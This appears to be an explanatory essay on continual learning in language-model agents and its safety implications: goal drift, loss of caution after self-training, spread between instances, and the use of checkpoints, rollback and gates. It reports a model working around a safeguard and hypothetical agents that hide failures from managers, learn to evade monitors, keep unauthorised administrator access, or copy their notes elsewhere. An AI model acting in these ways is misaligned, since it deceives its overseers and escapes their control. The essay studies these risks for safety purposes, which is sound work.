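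Forgetting can't explain every case. In at least one, the model stated, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was working around a safeguard. Reinforcement learning could produce this behaviour without giving the model any aim beyond the task. If stopping to ask gets a reward of 0 and finishing gets 1, even a 5% chance of finishing gives another attempt a higher expected reward than asking, unless the reward also penalises breaking the rules.

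Very determined pursuit of an assigned goal explains this behaviour well enough, so none of it is evidence of a long-term goal. OpenAI describes the model as acting "in pursuit of the user's goal", and the incidents it reports concern the task in hand, such as finding a solution or submitting a result. In the case where OpenAI mentions that the model was open about what it was doing, that openness also counts against a hidden aim. A long-term goal would be more plausible if the model had kept its unauthorised access after submitting the result, or had gone on using it after a user cancelled the task.

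## Learning that changes the weights during use

Developers normally finish training a model before they deploy it, and its weights then stay fixed until the next release. In continual learning by weight updates, training continues while the model is in use.

Suppose the agent is moving a company's records, and a manager tells it three times that an invoice counts from the date of delivery. If the agent learns through notes, it writes this rule in a file, and later calls follow it if their input includes the file. If the agent learns through its weights, software turns the three corrections into training examples and adjusts the weights until the model is likely to give the right answer. A month later, a call receives a table of invoices and uses the delivery date, although its input doesn't include the rule.

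In the notation used for a model call, the weights θ now change over time:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Δ(experience at t)

If the weights are fixed, an objective that first arises during a run must leave some trace in the agent's input or surroundings to affect a later call. If the weights change during the run, they can store the objective themselves, so a person could read every note and transcript the later call received and find no sign of it. The examples used to update the weights might still reveal the source of the behaviour, if the developer kept them.

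Many systems keep the original weights fixed and train a small addition, called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a large grid of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are thin grids. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with an inner width of 32 contain 262,144 together, or about 1.6% as many. If the developer stores the adapter separately, deleting it restores the original model exactly.

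### How SEAL turns a passage into a weight update

People usually choose the examples a model trains on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, present a system called SEAL in which the model writes its own. In their main test, the model has to learn a short passage well enough to answer questions about it without seeing it again:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of things that follow from it, which the researchers call a self-edit.
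2. Software trains a LoRA adapter on the list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage from memory. The share it gets right is the reward for the list.
4. The software tries five lists for each of 50 passages and keeps the best list for each.
5. It trains the model to write more lists like those 50, then repeats the process with new passages.

After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model, Qwen2.5-7B, on new passages. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

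| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own list, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Its own list, after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so how software prepares an experience for training matters greatly. Even the best result is modest, since the researchers chose passages that the model could fully understand when they were in its context. Keeping the text would have worked better for plain facts.

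Zweiger and colleagues also used SEAL for test-time training, which temporarily adapts the weights to a single problem. The model chose its own training settings for eight ARC puzzles that the researchers had picked as solvable with good settings. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before SEAL. If the software discards the update after each puzzle, the update doesn't affect later work.

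Lasting updates have a different problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model learned earlier. When SEAL learned eight passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell gradually but never collapsed. Zweiger and colleagues hadn't trained it to retain earlier passages. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the forgetting to the lack of any check between writing an edit and adopting it, and adds a gate that tests each edit for forgetting and rejects or weakens the harmful ones.

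SEAL also relies on a set of questions with known answers for every passage, which the records agent would seldom have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still has the passage, but the same model would then write both the training material and the test. If it had misunderstood the manager's rule, it could train itself on the mistake and mark its wrong answers correct.

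### Blocks that learn at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, try to reduce forgetting by redesigning the model. An ordinary transformer in use has two extremes. Attention takes each new token into account at once, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, never change. Their design, Hope, includes a chain of feed-forward blocks that change at different rates. In simplified form, block ℓ follows the rule

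every Cₗ tokens: θₗ ← θₗ − ηₗ × (gradient of the block's error over those tokens)

where ηₗ sets the size of the change. A block with a small C adapts quickly and soon forgets. A block with a large C learns more slowly and retains more, so the model can recover some of what the fast blocks lose.

Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama models to this design and taught them two languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model that relied on its context lost nearly everything it had learned. Hope with three extra levels of memory scored almost as high as the ordinary model did when it was taught each language separately. Hope therefore forgot much less, but two languages are a short sequence compared with a year of office work.

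Behrouz and colleagues also trained Hope from scratch. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a standard transformer. It was worse at recalling exact details. Hope found one long identifier in 16,000 tokens 24.8% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the transformer. A manager's instruction to leave one particular table alone is also an exact detail, more like the identifier than like general knowledge of a language.

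As with a Titans-style memory, an objective could persist in Hope's altered blocks only if the developer saved them between sessions.

### Three ways an agent's goals could change

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts, Subramani and Arike describe three ways lasting learning could change a model's goals. They count notes as "continual learning", but worry most about updates that people can't read and that can take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested.

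First, developers lose control over how training generalizes. Before release, they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour, but an agent that learns on the job trains on whatever the job rewards. Subramani and Arike compare this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. They also point to *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a research framework that trains personal agents on their users' replies and corrections. In one experiment, the agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Real jobs can also last for weeks, so their rewards could favour planning much further ahead.

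The second way is reflection, which Herd also discussed. An agent that asks whether a subgoal is worth pursuing may then question its larger goals and come to treat many separate values as cases of one simpler principle. A person who moves from ordinary morality to utilitarianism does something similar. A model that keeps nothing loses this conclusion when the conversation ends, but a continual learner could keep it.

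The third is spread between instances, which Alex Mallen described happening through shared notes. If many copies of a model shared weight updates, a change that began with one copy's experience could reach all of them, including copies that had never read anything the first one wrote.

In the series' fourth post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, Subramani and Arike take seriously the possibility that these changes won't happen, because agents may reflect only on strategy or good initial training may keep their values stable. They also see benefits in continual learning, since a developer could correct a fault soon after it appeared, and an agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better.

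### How much of this already happens with text

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested both kinds of learning. To study weight updates, they examined models that had trained on tasks the models generated themselves. In Absolute-Zero, for example, one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them. All of these models became less safe on tests such as whether they would help with a harmful request. The researchers also repeated the Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps, measured safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually.

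SEAgent, a computer-using agent that trains on tasks built around its recent failures, showed the change more plainly. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Nobody had trained it to do harm, so forgetting may explain much of the change. The new tasks did not reinforce the model's caution.

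These comparisons are between models before and after self-training, so they can't show whether self-generated tasks are worse than other further training that leaves safety out. Some of the models were also base models, which hadn't yet been trained as assistants and so had less caution to lose.

Shao and colleagues then left the weights fixed and changed only the text. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and summarized the strategies that had helped. With those summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and 20.6% of attacks succeeded, up from 0.6%. In another test, they gave seven leading models invented histories of which actions had earned good feedback. The models often copied the successful action when it no longer suited the case, as when a medical agent responded to a user who had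 been shot by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing.

So a large loss of caution doesn't require weight updates, although a loss that comes from text is easier to reverse.

| Claim | With text memory | What weight updates add |
|---|---|---|
| Work teaches the wrong lesson | Already happens in tests, as with the coding agent's summaries | The lesson applies even when no note reaches the call |
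| Reflection changes the agent's aims | Possible if the agent saves its conclusion, which people can read | The conclusion may exist only as changed numbers |
| A change spreads between instances | Already happened on OpenAI's message board | Every copy with the new weights has the change, with nothing to retrieve |
| Tests before release become less informative | True of any agent with a large memory | Taking the memory away no longer restores the tested model |

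Storing what an agent learns as text is riskier in one respect than storing it in the weights. If everything an agent has learned is in a folder of notes, the agent could copy the folder to another system and continue there with any suitable model. Copying its own weights would be much harder.

Reflection has the least evidence of any row, and *angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes experiments to fill the gap. A researcher could give a model two goals that normally apply in different situations, put it in a situation where they conflict, and train it on how it resolves the conflict. The results from Shao and colleagues do not show a new long-term goal. Their agents lost restraint or applied a rule of thumb too widely, and neither is steering towards an outcome beyond the task.

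More directed training can change a model further. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated areas. Shao and colleagues distinguish this from their own results because someone chooses the bad examples deliberately. But an agent that learned from its work could encounter such examples by accident. If the records agent received good feedback for hiding failed copies from the manager, nobody can yet confidently predict whether it would learn only to hide failed copies or to be dishonest more generally.

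### When safety training no longer comes last

Safety training currently has what Subramani and Arike call a last-mover advantage. Developers teach a model its abilities, train it to behave well, test the result and then freeze it. Learning during use would train the model further after that testing. In a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan similarly says that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change.

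Subramani and Arike add two less obvious losses. Some developers filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, but an agent that keeps learning could acquire it later. A malicious user could perhaps supply it one harmless-looking piece at a time. If the agent also learned from a monitor's verdicts on its actions, training would reward it for getting past the monitor.

Developers could try to restore the old order by adding a short round of safety training after every batch of updates. Together with the repeated safety tests that Mallen recommends, this would produce a cycle in which the model drifts, a test detects the change, the developer corrects it and the model drifts again.

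Such a cycle works well only against faults that the tests can find. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a given unwanted tendency, which then stays until a test catches it. If x is the chance that the model has the tendency after a round of testing, and c is the chance that a test catches it, then

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − c) × (xₜ + 0.01 × (1 − xₜ))

In the long run, x settles at about 0.1% when c is 0.9 and at about 8% when c is 0.1. Two tendencies that arise equally often would therefore differ in frequency by a factor of more than 70, because testing removes one far more often than the other. The gap could grow if developers trained the model on the test failures, since it might learn to pass the tests without losing the tendency.

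### Checkpoints, rollback and repeated tests

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and rollback means returning to one. Keeping regular checkpoints of a single model is practical. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a year of daily checkpoints would need about 20 terabytes. For an adapter with a hundredth as many parameters, a year of daily checkpoints would need about 200 gigabytes.

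Checkpoints also help developers find when a change began. Suppose a developer notices in December that the records agent has started to collect administrator passwords. If the tendency has persisted since it first appeared, the developer can test the checkpoint from the middle of the year, then the one from the middle of whichever half contains the start of the change, and so on. If the test is reliable, nine tests are enough to identify the day it began out of 365.

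Finding the day the damage happened doesn't show which lesson caused it. If the lessons are stored as text, a developer can test them one at a time. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) freezes an agent's memory partway through a series of tasks, removes one entry, and compares the agent's performance on later tasks with and without it, repeating the comparison five times for each entry. A single weight update may mix hundreds of experiences, so the developer would have to retrain without each one in turn to make the same comparison.

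Rollback also discards everything useful the agent has learned since the checkpoint, so a company will be reluctant to use it on suspicion alone. It restores only the weights. If the drifted agent had written "maintain administrator access" in its notes, the restored model would read that line the next time it ran, and any accounts the agent had created would still exist. To undo the change, a developer also has to restore the notes to the checkpoint date and check what the agent has done since then.

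It is better to catch a bad update before adopting it, as the gate in *STABLE* does for forgetting. Subramani and Arike suggest withholding an update until a monitor has approved the output that the agent would learn from. But small losses can add up if a gate compares each version only with the one before. If it accepts a fall of half a point in the refusal rate each time, 100 updates could lower the rate by 50 points without any being rejected. Such a gate could miss the kind of gradual decline that Shao and colleagues measured. Comparing every version with the original release as well would catch it. *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of an existing model, likewise says that evaluation has to establish what changed from the starting checkpoint.

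Testing versions one at a time still doesn't show how the system will change as it keeps learning. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues to test whole histories. A system would go through many simulated sessions, a second model would learn to predict how its behaviour develops, and a circuit breaker would pause or reverse the learning if the predictions began to fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour, or if the system could settle into any of several patterns and the tests find only one.

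Testing agents over a history of sessions is also useful when their weights are fixed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that memory settings can change what such a model does across sessions. It recommends tests that vary these settings, the order of events and the pauses between sessions. A company could start running these tests now, without waiting for weight updates to become common.

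### What developers actually run in late 2026

Subramani and Arike write that continual learning "largely doesn't exist yet" in language models, and that products such as Claude Code don't automatically update their weights from a user's work. Training on new experience often damages existing abilities, and it is often unclear what a model should learn from a piece of work.

Some models are periodically retrained on usage data. Cursor trains its Composer models on how real coding sessions turn out, and Subramani and Arike report updates as often as every five hours. Every user then gets the same new model. A correction from one customer may shift that model slightly, but Composer doesn't have separate weights for each customer's project. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* illustrates this distinction with a hypothetical monthly release trained on successful Claude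 Code sessions.

Shared retraining makes safety problems easier to test for and undo because the developer has only one version to manage, but any harmful behavior the model learns reaches every user. Updates for individual users would limit the harm to one user, but the developer would have perhaps a million slightly different models and could test few of them thoroughly. Per-user updates are still mainly a research subject. In *OpenClaw-RL*, for example, the user's device sends its interactions to a server that trains the model.

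Training for a single organisation comes between the two. *Learning in a world of notes* (November 2026), a post by the agent-memory company Engram, reported training LoRA adapters on top of notes about a particular workspace. A separate agent wrote the notes, which stayed fixed during training. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across three workspaces, one of them Engram's own. These are a vendor's results on its own method, although it tested the models on tasks they hadn't trained on.

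Engram trained each model in advance, on a snapshot, so this isn't learning during use either. The trained model still beat the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. Engram concludes that the model had learned general strategies for using notes and hadn't memorized their contents. That is useful in an office assistant, but it also means that if training had taught the model something unwanted, rewriting the notes might not have removed it.
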